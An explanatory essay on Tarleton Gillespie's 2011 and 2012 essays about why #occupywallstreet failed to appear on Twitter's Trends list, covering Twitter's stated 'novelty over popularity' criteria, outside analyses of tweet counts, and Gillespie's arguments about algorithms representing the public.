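# Tarleton Gillespie's "Can an Algorithm Be Wrong?": Twitter Trends and Occupy Wall Street

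## The Occupy Wall Street dispute and Twitter's account of its Trends list

"Can an Algorithm Be Wrong?" is an essay by Tarleton Gillespie, then a communication scholar at Cornell University, about a dispute between Twitter and supporters of the protest movement Occupy Wall Street. In the autumn of 2011, these supporters noticed that the movement's main hashtag, #occupywallstreet, was missing from Twitter's Trends list, a short public list of terms that Twitter's software identified as surging. Some of them accused the company of censorship. Gillespie first published *Can an algorithm be wrong?* (2011) on the blog Culture Digitally, and the Social Media Collective, a Microsoft Research blog, carried it on 19 October 2011. He reworked it for the magazine Limn as *Can an Algorithm be Wrong?* (2012).

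### The protest and the list

Occupy Wall Street began on 17 September 2011, when demonstrators set up camp in Zuccotti Park, a privately owned public square in New York's financial district. They were protesting against economic inequality and corporate influence on politics, under the slogan "We are the 99%", and camps in other cities soon took up the name. According to a Reuters analysis carried by Firstpost, the hashtag predated the camp, but few people used it that summer. One tweet on 5 August drew seven retweets, largely from organic food supporters and poets. The hashtag was not used in any volume until about 11 p.m. on 16 September, the night before the occupation.

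Twitter in 2011 was a service for public posts, or tweets, of at most 140 characters. Users chose whose tweets to follow and could retweet them to their own followers. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of all tweets. Twitter reported more than 95 million a day in a December 2010 blog post, *To Trend or Not to Trend...* (2010), and a year later NPR reported 250 million in *How Twitter's Trending Algorithm Picks Its Topics*. The Trends list, which Twitter introduced in the summer of 2008, reduced this volume to ten terms on the home page, either for the whole world or for a country or city that the user picked. The list was not tailored to individual users until June 2012, when Twitter began to adjust it to the accounts each person followed, according to The Next Web's *Twitter tweaks its algorithm to better tailor trends to your tastes* (2012).

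Millions of people saw the Trends list, and television programmes hired consultants to get onto it. One consultant, Jason Pollock, told NPR that contestants on the singing show *The Voice* launched hashtags such as #TeamNakia with help from paid staff, and that people on Twitter would switch on a show when they saw it trending. Activists hoped for a similar effect. Occupy Wall Street was slow to break into the mainstream media, as The Conversation's *Did Twitter censor Occupy Wall Street?* observed, and it needed to reach sympathetic strangers. A hashtag ordinarily reaches people who search for it or follow someone using it, but a place among the ten trending terms would show it to everyone else as well.

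### The accusation and the denial

On 1 October police arrested about 700 marchers on the Brooklyn Bridge. Many Twitter users were angry that #occupywallstreet was not trending that day, and a writer on the political site Daily Kos asked whether Twitter was blocking it. The hashtag was trending in other countries but not in the United States, which raised suspicions, as Social Media Today noted. Some activists made the same complaint about 17 September, the first day of the occupation. Users shared charts from outside counting sites, in which the hashtag appeared to be used more than terms that had made the list.

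Sean Garrett, Twitter's vice president of communications, suggested in a reply on the question-and-answer site Quora that the outsiders' results differed most likely because they had no access to the Trends algorithm and perhaps none to the "firehose", the complete stream of tweets. The company was blunter with the news site BetaBeat, saying that it was not blocking terms related to the protest "in any way, shape or form" and that trending topics "reward discussions that are new to Twitter". Nieman Lab's *Why hasn't #OccupyWallStreet trended in New York?* (2011) quoted both remarks on 17 October.

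By then the claim that the hashtag had never trended was false. Nieman Lab, drawing on an analysis by Gilad Lotan of the company SocialFlow, reported that it had trended in Vancouver, Portland and San Francisco, though not in New York. #OccupyBoston had trended in many American cities but never in Boston. A blanket ban on the terms would have kept them off those lists too, so the remaining question was why the hashtags were missing in the cities where the protests were happening.

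The denials did not persuade everyone. Dave Copeland's Daily Dot article, *Protesters cry censorship*, collected tweets from supporters who took the crude jokes that did trend as proof of censorship. In November, the Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *Twitter Silencing Occupy Wall Street?* that many activists believed Twitter was acting for corporate interests. It offered as a motive JPMorgan Chase's investment in a fund that held about $400 million of Twitter shares. The investment is a reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence that anyone altered the list.

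Police cleared Zuccotti Park in the early hours of 15 November, and terms about the protest trended across the United States and, briefly, worldwide. They included "The NYPD", "Foley Square" and a misspelling of the park's name, all terms that few people had been using the day before. Nieman Lab's *In which Occupy Wall Street (though not #occupywallstreet) finally trends on Twitter* (2011) recorded that neither #occupywallstreet nor its short form #ows was among them, though supporters had been using both for two months. In December the journalist Susie Cagle told NPR she was surprised that Occupy Oakland was not trending a month into the protests there, even when its hashtag was scrolling past too fast to read. Twitter's Matt Graves answered that the list reflected what people were talking about more at that moment than a minute, an hour or a day earlier.

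Twitter had faced this charge before. In the spring of 2010, fans of the singer Justin Bieber accused it of censoring him. People then complained about #flotilla, the hashtag for the ships that tried to reach Gaza at the end of May, and in June about #iranelection. The largest dispute came in December, when #wikileaks was missing from the list even though WikiLeaks' release of American diplomatic cables led the news. Gillespie also cites disputes over the student demonstrations in Britain that year (#demo2010), the execution of Troy Davis in Georgia in September 2011 and the death of Steve Jobs two weeks later.

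Twitter denied blocking these political terms, but it did intervene in the list in other ways. It removed some topics by hand, including a racist one, according to OpenNet Initiative's *#iranelection Censored?*. Gillespie's 2011 essay cites a Twitter engineer's acknowledgement that the list excluded profanity, and notes that it also included terms from promotional partners that were not otherwise surging. People were right to suspect that Twitter intervened in the list, but no one has shown that it did so with #occupywallstreet.

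### What Twitter said it measured

The rule that mattered most to these disputes dates from May 2010, when Twitter announced a new algorithm that would favor topics that were "immediately popular" over topics that had been popular for a while or on a daily basis. Until then, Justin Bieber's name had been among the ten terms for months, whether or not he was in the news. According to Search Engine Land's *Twitter's Trending Topics Algorithm Updated To Show "Immediately Popular" Trends*, Twitter said the change was meant to help people discover breaking news and that its local lists already worked this way. Twitter also planned to add a separate "most popular" algorithm later, according to TheWrap's *Twitter Tweaks Trending Topics; Justin Bieber Sad*.

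The change was a general rule, but it was widely understood that it would affect Bieber. Twitter apologised to him directly, and AP wrote in *The year in retweets* (2010) that the company had altered its counting "to effectively exclude him". He still came eighth in Twitter's ranking of the year's top trends.

Twitter gave its fullest account of Trends on 8 December 2010, in reply to the WikiLeaks complaints. It said it was "absolutely not" blocking the term. Its software, it wrote, was meant to identify topics that people were discussing more now than before, a principle it called "novelty over popularity". Twitter gave two reasons why a well-known topic might fail to trend. Interest might be less widespread than the topic's followers believed, or the conversation might not be speeding up enough relative to its level on an average day. Twitter said the second reason explained why #wikileaks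 had not trended that week.

Josh Elman, who worked on Trends at Twitter, had already given a more detailed explanation on 5 and 6 December, when he answered questions in the comments on Student Activism, the blog of the historian Angus Johnston, who was charting the WikiLeaks traffic. Elman described a history model of the average use of each term over hours and days. He said the software compared the most recent period with that model to find conversation "immediately well above average". The terms that stood out most went on the list, an approach he called "velocity" over "volume". He also said that the software took account of how diverse the tweets and their senders were. WikiLeaks terms were showing up on Twitter's internal dashboards, he wrote, but were not reaching the top ten.

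Gillespie's 2012 essay drew four tests from such statements and attributed them to Twitter's blog and to an engineer's comments under Johnston's post. The tests are whether use of the term is accelerating rapidly, whether it spans several clusters of users who are already closely connected to one another, whether the tweets are original or mostly retweets of the same post, and whether the term has trended before, in which case it must meet a higher threshold. Twitter's own statements support some of these tests much better than others.

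#### A rise above the baseline

The first test has the firmest support, since the blog post, Elman and Graves all describe it. It compares a term's present volume with its usual volume, the baseline. If *x* is the present number of tweets an hour, *μ* the baseline and *σ* the standard deviation (the typical size of the term's ordinary ups and downs), the software could compute the ratio *x*/*μ* or the number of standard deviations from the baseline, (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*. Twitter did not say whether it used either measure.

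An invented example shows how far such measures can depart from a simple count.

| | Term A | Term B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (tweets an hour) | 10,000 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 1,000 | 25 |
| Present volume | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Ratio to baseline | 1.2 | 20 |
| Standard deviations above baseline | 2 | 38 |

Term A has twelve times the volume of Term B, so it ranks above Term B on a list of the most used terms. It also gained more tweets, 2,000 against 950. But Term B scores much higher on both measures of surprise. A person who sees 12,000 tweets an hour on one subject, and finds a term with 1,000 on the list instead, could easily suspect that the list had been manipulated.

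If Term B stays at 1,000 tweets an hour, its baseline climbs towards 1,000 as the busy hours enter its history, and the ratio falls towards 1. The term then no longer qualifies for the list, although people are using it exactly as much as on the day it trended. Elman explained the absence of #wikileaks in this way, saying that discussion had spiked at first, when #cablegate, another hashtag for the leaked cables, did trend, and had then stayed fairly constant.

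A hashtag that grows steadily does little better. Suppose, in another invented example, that a hashtag grows by 10 per cent every day and the software compares each day with the average of the previous seven. The hashtag almost doubles in a week, but each day it is only about 1.4 times its baseline. A movement that gains supporters every day can therefore lose its place on the list to a joke that began circulating that day.

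How large a surge looks depends heavily on the length of the history it is compared with. A week-old surge looks ordinary compared with the average of the past two days, but still enormous compared with the average of the past six months. Elman's "hours/days" suggests a short comparison period, but he gave no figure.

#### Spread across users

Elman's phrase "diversity of people" implies that a thousand tweets from a thousand users count for more than a thousand tweets from fifty. Such a rule makes it harder for spammers to force a term onto the list, and Elman said in a later comment that Twitter constantly adjusted its software partly to fight spam. He also wrote that the WikiLeaks discussion was high in volume "particularly in certain demographics" but not that popular across all of Twitter. He added that a subject can seem to be everywhere when it is not, because people follow others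 who share their interests.

That is not yet a test for clusters, which would require the software to map who follows whom and check whether a term had jumped from one closely connected group to another. In the Student Activism thread, the idea came from an outsider, a software engineer who posted as MrTiggr. He guessed that the WikiLeaks account's nearly 400,000 followers formed one huge cluster, where talk of WikiLeaks was normal and so could never register as a trend. He presented this as an assumption he meant to check. Gillespie treats the cluster test as Twitter's own but concedes that how the company defined and measured clusters "remains opaque".

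#### Original posts and repeat appearances

The retweet test has a similar history. Elman said that the diversity of the tweets counted. Another commenter, Alle Segretti, presumed this meant that the software ignored or discounted retweets, and advised WikiLeaks supporters to reword messages instead of retweeting them. Elman did not say whether retweets counted less, or by how much, and the December post does not cover this either.

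Liz Pullen of What the Trend, a site that tracked trending terms, made the thread's most detailed remarks on the higher bar for repeat appearances. She believed that the threshold rose once a term had trended strongly for a certain time, and said that nobody outside Twitter knew how long that was. She wrote that fans of Korean pop bands got around it by inventing a new hashtag nearly every week and getting each one into the top ten. Twitter may have had a separate rule of this kind, which would fit its later remark about rewarding discussions "new to Twitter". But Elman's history model produces much the same effect without one, because a term that has just trended has many recent tweets and therefore a high baseline.

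Twitter never published the formula. Elman said he could not go into the full algorithm, and precise details would have helped spammers and marketers push their own terms onto the list. Twitter's statements are good evidence of what the company said it was trying to measure, but much weaker evidence of what the software did on a given afternoon in October 2011. They omit the weights, the thresholds and the length of the history, as well as practical limits that could also have shaped the results. When Twitter later rebuilt the system, SmartCompany reported that the company admitted the old one had run on a single Java virtual machine, in effect one program on one computer, and could "only process a small window of Tweets at a time".

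## What Gillespie argued in 2011 and 2012

Gillespie accepted Gilad Lotan's conclusion that Twitter had not blocked #occupywallstreet, and Angus Johnston's similar conclusion about #wikileaks. He asked what people must believe about the Trends list to call it "wrong". His answer in 2011 was an argument about trust in automated lists, which by 2012 he had turned into an argument about who can claim to know the mind of the public.

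### The 2011 essay

Gillespie first considered Twitter's motives. The company had welcomed the claim that it helped the recent uprisings in the Arab world and used that reputation to promote itself, so hiding a protest movement would have undermined its own marketing. It would also have achieved little, because anyone could still read the tweets, a point Gillespie took from Johnston. In the 2011 essay, he described #occupywallstreet as the kind of term Twitter should have wanted on its list. This makes deliberate blocking unlikely, but does not rule it out. Twitter could have valued its reputation for helping protesters abroad and still been nervous about a protest against banks at home. And even with the tweets visible, keeping the term off the list would have denied the protest a wider audience.

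Gillespie argued that even without censorship of this kind, Twitter curated the list through its criteria, its profanity rule and its paid entries. He added that when users broke certain rules about profiles, tweets or hashtags, Twitter curated the list less visibly by leaving their tweets out of search and Trends, so those tweets could not compete for a place. Gillespie called the profanity rule "traditional censorship" and rejected only the specific charge that Twitter had suppressed these political terms.

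Gillespie thought that a list such as "most popular" or "best selling" gets its authority from "the presumption that it has not been curated". Newspapers are also curated, but their readers know it. In December 2011 he told NPR that people would find it hard to think about an algorithm's involvement the way they think about that of a newspaper editor, who might step in and say that one story matters more than another. NPR added that Twitter's software, like many human editors, favored the latest news over a continuing story.

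Twitter could not easily clear up the misunderstanding. Gillespie imagined the company asking its users to rate the list and help improve it, but they would need to know how it worked, and explaining it to them would also inform spammers, political activists and pranksters. As long as the criteria stayed secret, he wrote, people could always interpret a topic's absence from the list as censorship. #occupywallstreet might be missing because Twitter had blocked it, because it was popular but not spiking, or because it was less popular than its supporters thought, and "we can never really tell which".

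That conclusion is too strong, because Twitter had options between publishing the formula and keeping everything secret. It could have let an outside auditor inspect its records in confidence, or published a log of the terms its staff removed. Either would have helped show whether Twitter had blocked terms, without revealing to spammers how the software weighed a tweet.

Gillespie cared more about the last step of his argument, which concerns "our emerging and powerful faith" in algorithms. Twitter defines what a trend is, but people read the list as a measure of what matters and want it to be impartial. They especially want it to confirm that everyone is talking about the subject they care about. When it doesn't, he argued, they sometimes find it easier to believe that someone falsified the result than to accept that every such result depends on how somebody chose to produce it.

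Salon's shortened reprint, *Our misplaced faith in Twitter Trends* (2011), put this last step in its title. It omitted the passages on why Twitter had little reason to censor the protest and why the protesters would suspect it anyway. Salon's readers therefore read the claim about faith without Gillespie's best evidence for a different explanation, that many of the accusers distrusted Twitter as a corporation.

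### What changed in 2012

The 2012 essay differs from the blog post more than Gillespie suggested in his *Announcement* of the Limn issue, where he called it "a slightly expanded version". In 2011 he wrote that, most importantly, people might be unwilling or unable to see how much they depended on these tools. In 2012 he gave the most weight instead to people's failure to recognise that such algorithms try to represent what the public wants, and so raise the old political problem of who may speak for it. He also dropped the profanity rule and the paid entries from the argument, so the case for calling the list curated now depends on the criteria alone.

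The three possible explanations of an absence became seven. In paraphrase, #occupywallstreet might not be trending because:

1. Twitter is deliberately censoring it.
2. Fewer people are using it than its supporters think.
3. Many people are using it, but at a steady rate.
4. Its use is spiking, but not in a way the software can detect.
5. Its use is spiking, but some pop-culture topic is spiking more.
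6. People have gamed the list to push pop-culture topics above it.
7. It has never trended, and so has never had the extra attention that trending brings.

Gillespie wrote that nobody outside Twitter could be certain which of the seven explanations was true. They need not be equally likely, though, and several could be true at once. For instance, the hashtag's appearance on other cities' lists makes a ban less likely but hardly affects the explanation that its use was steady.

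The seventh explanation is the most original, and it marks a change of mind. In 2011 Gillespie had said it was "not in fact clear" whether a place on the list enlarged a term's audience. In 2012 he called Trends "both feedback and feedback loop", since people may discuss a term more because it trends. In an invented example, a term needs 1,000 tweets an hour to make the list, and a place on it raises its hourly tweets by 50%. A hashtag with 1,010 tweets rises to 1,515, while one with 990 stays where it is. An observer who arrives an hour later sees a large gap between two subjects that had attracted almost the same interest. The loop can explain why a hashtag that narrowly missed the list stayed off it, but it cannot explain the initial miss, because a term has to reach the threshold before it can benefit.

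In the new essay, Gillespie also grouped Trends with opinion polls, censuses, street interviews and elections as ways of finding out what the public thinks or does. Unlike a census taker's estimate or a newspaper editor's judgment, the Trends list appears to rest on a complete count of what people are saying, and Twitter shows it to them while they are still talking. Gillespie thought that Twitter and its users each had conflicting aims. Twitter wanted to report what its users cared about but also to draw them into new conversations, while users wanted an accurate picture of the public but also wanted to appear in it.

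He added that there is "no benchmark" for checking the results. Election pollsters can compare their forecasts with the vote, but no later event shows what was really trending on a given afternoon. Outsiders can count tweets, but a count measures something different from Trends, so it can't show whether Trends is right.

### A political choice about clusters

If no independent fact determines what a trend is, somebody has to choose a definition, and Gillespie argued that this choice has political effects. A higher threshold for terms that have trended before favours new subjects over persistent problems, and memes over movements that grow slowly. He noted that critics had long said the same of broadcast news. Nieman Lab had complained in October 2011 that newsrooms, like Trends, make lasting stories compete for space with passing ones. Twitter also chose to count only activity on Twitter,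 whereas a different list might reward a subject surging on Facebook, on blogs and in the press at the same time.

Gillespie wrote most about Twitter's preference for terms that cross from one cluster of users to another. He imagined a list that instead favored a term that "powerfully ignites a single cluster of users". Such a list would show everyone what a small, committed community was discussing intensely, and might put new issues on the public agenda, whereas Twitter's list repeated familiar ones. He therefore saw Twitter's preference as a political choice, "more Habermas (1989) than Mouffe (2000)" in its implied theory of political dialogue.

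Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, held that democracy should aim at agreement, which people can reach if they set aside their own interests and reason together. Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, replied in works such as *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000) that conflict is permanent and every consensus excludes someone, so a democracy must give opponents room to confront each other.

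The comparison is suggestive but loose. A list that favours terms from many clusters rewards breadth, which does not require agreement, let alone reasoned agreement. Thousands of strangers can use the same joke hashtag without exchanging an argument. Johnston had noticed the problem in December 2010, when he wrote on Student Activism that "Sundays" could trend because unconnected people were tweeting about different things. A group talking heatedly among themselves is not an example of what Mouffe wanted either, since they may never meet an opponent. Gillespie's imagined list comes closer to Mouffe only because it would show the group's discussion to everyone else. Not all political theorists treat the two positions as mutually exclusive. In *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, Knops (2012) proposed a way to reconcile them.

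Gillespie also claimed that his alternative list "certainly would have regarded #occupywallstreet more highly". He had no data on whether the hashtag's users formed a single cluster, and a rule about clusters would still have left it at a disadvantage for its steady use. The list would have rewarded every other close-knit group too, including fans of Korean pop bands. His argument also depends on the criterion with the weakest support in Twitter's statements. His broader point still holds, because those statements better support a preference for a diversity of people. That preference also puts scattered interest ahead of concentrated interest, and a designer could reasonably have decided otherwise.

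Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, took Mouffe's theory further in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (2016). She cites Gillespie's later work and not the Limn essay, but she starts from a similar difficulty. Ranking algorithms pick one clear winner from many possible results and hide the contest between them, which seems the reverse of what Mouffe recommended. Crawford proposed looking beyond the calculation to the people who design it, try to game it and argue about it.

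One of her examples is the search on the discussion site Reddit for the Boston Marathon bombers in April 2013. Some users suspected Sunil Tripathi, a missing student who had nothing to do with the attack, and votes pushed that theory to the top of the discussion. Anyone who looked only at the ranking would have thought that Reddit users agreed with the theory, but surviving comments show that some called it a witch hunt while it was spreading. Another example is *Time* magazine's 2009 online poll of the world's most influential people. Members of the forum 4chan wrote programs that voted automatically, made the forum's founder the winner, and ordered the top 21 names so that their first letters spelled out a message.

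On this view, the Trends dispute includes the television consultants, the fans who evaded the rules, the protesters' charts and the Twitter engineer who answered critics on a historian's blog. Crawford thought calls for companies to reveal their algorithms would probably fail, and suggested that sites copy Wikipedia, which makes public each page's history and the arguments behind it. A public record of disputed removals would not help anyone game the algorithm, so her approach partly avoids the secrecy problem.

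The contest around Trends was very unequal because Twitter could change the list's rules without telling the activists who complained about it. Mouffe wanted citizens to have a choice between "real alternatives", and the right to protest about the only list on the home page did not give them that choice.

### Calculated publics and "the algorithm"

Gillespie developed the 2012 claim about representation in the chapter "The Relevance of Algorithms" (2014), where he introduced the term "calculated publics". A calculated public is a picture of a group of people that an algorithm produces and shows to its users. Crawford illustrates it with Amazon's line "Customers who bought this item also bought". A shopper sees a group that seems to share tastes, but cannot find out who belongs to it, why they bought the item or whether they liked it. Gillespie wrote that such a group might overlap with the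 public the user was looking for, roughly approximate it, or have nothing to do with it. The Trends list likewise presents a "we" whose membership only Twitter can calculate.

He also became warier of the word "algorithm". In *Algorithm*, a draft for a book of keywords, Gillespie (2014) explained that for engineers an algorithm is just a series of steps for getting a result from data. The decisions that matter socially mostly come earlier, when people choose a goal and something measurable to stand for it, or later, when they adjust thresholds. Journalists and scholars use "the algorithm" to mean all of this, along with the data, the machines and the staff. This shorthand is convenient, but it can hide the people responsible, and companies can use it to distance themselves from an unwelcome result.

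People at Twitter decided that the purpose of the Trends list was to favor novelty over popularity, and engineers could have written many different programs to do that. Changing the program while keeping the goal might not have helped the Occupy protesters at all.

In *#Trendingistrending* (2016), a chapter in the collection *Algorithmic Cultures*, Gillespie warned against treating "the algorithm" as a single, self-contained cause that acts on a previously untouched culture, and said he might have done so himself. He placed trending lists in a longer history of publishing what is popular. His main example is *American Top 40*, a radio programme that counted down the hits from the sales charts of the music magazine *Billboard*. It began on seven stations in 1970 and eventually reached more than a thousand. Listeners could enjoy the countdown without knowing how *Billboard* made its charts,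 but they argued about who belonged on it and whether it slighted hip-hop, metal and country. Such lists invite these disputes because they are vague about who "we" are. On Twitter, Gillespie wrote, subjects important to Black users seldom reached the threshold for trending, and when they did, some other users reacted with hostility, asking what those subjects were doing there.

### Three meanings of "wrong"

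Near the end of the 2011 essay, Gillespie asked whether the algorithm that left out #occupywallstreet was assessing events correctly, using the wrong criteria, or serving interests that had diverted it from its purpose. He did not develop these questions into a scheme, but together with his 2012 argument about representation, they suggest three ways an algorithm can be wrong, each requiring different evidence.

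A programming error, bad data or interference can make a list deviate from its own rules. Gillespie gave NPR the example of Amazon, which kept adult books off its best-seller list. When someone mistakenly classified gay-themed books as adult, they vanished from the list too, though under Amazon's own rule they should have stayed. If a Twitter employee had secretly removed #occupywallstreet, that would have been the same kind of fault, and the company's internal records could have shown it.

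A list can also work as designed and measure the wrong thing. Twitter evidently thought so in 2010, when it stopped rewarding the constant popularity of Justin Bieber, even though the old software had counted his fans correctly. Server records cannot settle a disagreement about what the list should be for. In 2011 Gillespie thought Twitter might even agree with its critics that #wikileaks deserved a place on it.

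Finally, a list can misrepresent the public, depending on how people read it as well as how the software works. An accurate list of topics that suddenly surged among Twitter users misleads viewers when a television presenter offers it as what the country cares about. The lack of a benchmark matters most for this kind of error. Gillespie observed in 2016 that trending algorithms only have to avoid being completely wrong, not be strictly accurate.

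A list can have one of these three faults without the others. According to Twitter, #occupywallstreet was missing because the software worked as its designers intended. Even if that is true, the protesters could still reasonably say that the list measured the wrong thing and gave a poor picture of public concern. Gillespie asks in his title whether an algorithm can be wrong, but his argument is mostly about these last two complaints, which are about mistakes made by the people who design the list or the people who read it.

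### Does an accusation of censorship imply faith in the list?

Gillespie stated the inference most plainly in the 2012 essay, where he wrote that calling censorship the best or only explanation for the missing hashtag "implies that Trends is otherwise an accurate barometer of the public discussion". This is surely true of some of the accusers, who saw a busy hashtag, assumed that an unmanipulated list would include it, and concluded that somebody had interfered.

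A user can also reach the same accusation through distrust of Twitter rather than confidence in the list. A calculation with invented numbers, which assumes that blocking always works, shows the difference. Take a user who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that Twitter would block a protest hashtag, and that an uncensored list would miss one this busy only 1 time in 100. When the hashtag fails to appear, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the probability of blocking to about 50 per cent. If the same user had known that the list favours novelty, and had expected an uncensored list to miss such a hashtag 80 times in 100, the result would have been just over 1 per cent. A user who knows about the preference for novelty but already thought Twitter as likely as not to block the term arrives at 56 per cent, almost entirely because of that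 distrust.

Gillespie partly conceded this. In 2011 he wrote that censorship would fit the supporters' worldview, since Amazon, PayPal and Mastercard had already acted against WikiLeaks, and Occupy's supporters could easily believe that Twitter the corporation sided with Wall Street. In 2012 he acknowledged that some people repeated the charge casually, to show that they belonged, out of frustration, or from a deep anxiety about corporations. He then set these people aside to focus on those who made the charge "with more care and conviction". But a settled distrust of corporations would also produce conviction, so conviction does not show that the accusers trusted the list.

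Both essays infer what people believed from the complaints they posted. Neither reports interviews or a survey, and people who complain about a list are a poor sample of those who use it. Someone who complained might also have had no faith in the list but cared about it because other people trusted it. Gillespie came close to saying so in a 2016 chapter, where he wrote that the Occupy protesters may have been mistaken about why their hashtag did not trend, but that their worries were not groundless as long as CNN and much of the public took trending to mean importance. In the same chapter he suggested that scholars had underestimated how hesitant many users already were about algorithms, which is a considerable retreat from the "powerful faith" of 2011.

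## What outsiders' counts of tweets showed

Gillespie based his view that Twitter had blocked neither #wikileaks nor #occupywallstreet on work by Angus Johnston and Gilad Lotan, not on his own counts of tweets. They had compared the Trends list with outside records of what people were tweeting. Anyone could make this kind of comparison using two websites. Trendistic charted the share of all tweets that contained a given term, and Twend It logged when each term had been on the Trends list, so users could look for terms that seemed to be tweeted often enough to trend but had not.

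### "Wikileaks", "Sundays" and "Lenon"

Johnston wrote four posts about WikiLeaks in two weeks, and his view changed over that time. The first appeared on Student Activism on 28 November 2010, the day WikiLeaks released the first of the American cables. For a while that afternoon, one tweet in fifty was about WikiLeaks, roughly three times as many as mentioned Justin Bieber, yet a Bieber hashtag with a tenth of the volume of #wikileaks topped the worldwide list. Johnston saw nothing sinister in this, because #wikileaks already had a lot of everyday traffic and many of that day's tweets were retweets. The new hashtag #cablegate had also reached the top of the list with far fewer tweets, which he thought should "quiet the conspiracy theorists".

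A week later Johnston was less sure. In his second post on Student Activism, he compared WikiLeaks with the film *Inception*, which had spent 39 days on the list that summer without passing 0.4 per cent of all tweets. WikiLeaks had passed 2 per cent twice in a week and had not yet fallen below the film's highest share. At its peak, the name appeared in more tweets than the word "or". Johnston still guessed that the algorithm was responsible, but called it "a really screwed up algorithm".

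Later the same day, Johnston published the comparison that drew the most attention, again on Student Activism. He charted "Wikileaks" and "Sundays" over 180 days. "Wikileaks" had trended for 38 hours around a spike in late July and for less than two hours around a smaller one on 21 August. It did not trend during a third surge in October, or on 29 November, when its volume was four times the August peak. "Sundays" had trended four times in two months, including for more than twelve hours on the day he posted the comparison. People use the word every weekend, and its volume was so low that it barely showed on the same chart. On two of the four occasions, the volume was ordinary even for "Sundays". Johnston wrote that if his data were accurate, "something very very strange is going on".

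Josh Elman of Twitter replied in the comments that on some Sundays everyone tweets the word "Sundays", while on most other days nobody does, so it rises far above its average. A weekly habit can be mistaken for news this way. Suppose a word gets 100 tweets an hour from Monday to Saturday and 1,000 on Sunday. The average for the previous seven days is about 229, so every Sunday its count is more than four times the average. But that would make "Sundays" a candidate every week, which does not explain why it trended on some ordinary Sundays and not on others. Perhaps other terms scored lower on the Sundays when it trended, since a term needed only to be among the top ten. Johnston could not check this, because he had no record of the terms that came eleventh or twelfth.

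He also gave Elman some figures for "Assange", the surname of WikiLeaks' founder. The name had trended in July, August and October, when it peaked at between 0.04 and 0.13 per cent of tweets. It did not trend on 30 November at 0.29 per cent, or on 3 December at 0.55 per cent. A short baseline could explain why it did not trend on 3 December, because its share had only about doubled from 0.26 per cent two days earlier. The 30 November case is harder to judge without figures for the days before it.

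Johnston asked for examples of other news terms that had surged but failed to trend, which was a good way to test for political interference. Elman offered the BP oil spill, but Johnston replied that it had trended every day for months before dropping off. A commenter, Maritza van den Heuvel, gave a better example, a Harry Potter film that there was no obvious political reason to hide. When the film opened that November, its share of tweets rose from 0.14 to 0.85 per cent in two days, but the only related term to trend over the opening weekend was "Dobby", the name of a character.

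The fourth post, published on Student Activism on 11 December, began with the fact that "Lenon" trended on the anniversary of John Lennon's murder and "Lennon" did not. People mention Lennon every day, so a rise in the correct spelling was less unusual than a rise in the misspelling. Johnston also guessed that Spanish speakers were more likely to make the mistake, which would have spread "Lenon" across a wider range of users. One reader objected that many of the tweets came from a joke about misspelled Beatles and from people asking why "Lenon" was trending. Johnston replied that these tweets came after the term started trending and only kept it on the list.

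Gillespie's 2011 essay cites all four posts as "debunking the charge of censorship around #wikileaks". That describes the first post but not the series. By the fourth, Johnston thought it unlikely that Twitter had singled out WikiLeaks, though he qualified this with "Probably". But he thought Twitter had kept WikiLeaks off the list on purpose, by choosing a design that favored jokes, celebrity deaths and passing curiosities over long-running political stories. He wrote that most other sensible designs would have put WikiLeaks at the top. He noted that Twitter had begun selling sponsored places on the list that June and so had a financial interest in getting people to look at it. When a reader called his headline misleading, he changed "Stopped" to "Kept", but repeated that "intentional Twitter policy" had prevented WikiLeaks from trending.

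His conclusion is close to Gillespie's own point that the criteria are a political choice, but he takes a harsher view of the motive. The traffic figures support the claim that the design put such stories at a disadvantage, but they don't show that Twitter wanted this result. A company that only wanted to report breaking news could have built the same list and accepted that disadvantage.

### Counting people as well as tweets

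The researcher Devin Gaffney looked at how many different people were using a term, which Johnston's charts could not show. In June 2010 he helped the OpenNet Initiative, a project that studied internet censorship, examine a petition claiming that #iranelection had been producing up to ten times as many tweets a minute as the top trending topics. They collected tweets for two hours and found 33,166 with #worldcup from 23,396 users, about 1.4 each, and 897 with #iranelection from 133 users, nearly seven each. They judged the petition's claims "largely groundless". But the petition was about 12 June, the anniversary of the Iranian election protests, and they took their sample on 18 June, when one would expect to find a small group of committed users still using the hashtag.

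WikiLeaks was a very different case. Gaffney (2010), in *#WikiLeaks & Twitter Trending Topics*, reported on 781,092 tweets that he had collected between the afternoon of 6 December and the following afternoon. Some of his counts were:

| Term | Tweets | Users | Tweets per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| lol | 110,045 | 62,541 | 1.8 |
| wikileaks | 103,515 | 64,892 | 1.6 |
| #alliwant | 95,729 | 67,548 | 1.4 |
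| Elizabeth Edwards | 37,745 | 29,555 | 1.3 |
| #cablegate | 18,815 | 10,725 | 1.8 |
| VnezuelaLovesBiebs | 1,891 | 587 | 3.2 |

A handful of enthusiasts could not have produced the WikiLeaks figures. The figures also seem to conflict with Elman's statement that #cablegate had far exceeded "Wikileaks" in both velocity and diversity when it trended, because they show "Wikileaks" with six times as many users as #cablegate and fewer tweets per user. But Elman was talking about the end of November, and Gaffney's figures are from a week later. Tweets per user is also a crude measure of diversity. It can show whether a few people are tweeting constantly, but not whether 60,000 users are strangers or all follow one another.

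Gaffney concluded that Twitter had not blacklisted the term "WikiLeaks" and that it had failed to trend because its traffic was not rising fast enough compared with its own past. He still thought it "perhaps should have been a trending topic" and that the algorithm might need an overhaul. He also wrote that outsiders could quite easily uncover any major interference by hand, because so much of Twitter's data was open. His own study suggests otherwise, since a blocked term and a term with a high baseline would have looked the same in his table.

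### The Occupy hashtags

Lotan had an advantage over Johnston and Gaffney because he looked at Twitter's lists for individual cities. According to Nieman Lab, he examined every Occupy term that had trended since the protests began, along with its volume and when and where it trended. He mainly found that #occupywallstreet had grown steadily, and that a term that rises without a clear spike may never trend. This accounts well for where the hashtag trended. People in New York had been using it since the first night, so the baseline there was high, while in Vancouver or Portland it was still new when interest took off. The explanation also fits #OccupyBoston, which trended in other cities but not in Boston. The only related terms to trend there were "Dewey Sq" and "Dewey Square", the site of the camp, according to a passage quoted in The Rumpus' *#OccupyWallStreet not trending in New York* (2011).

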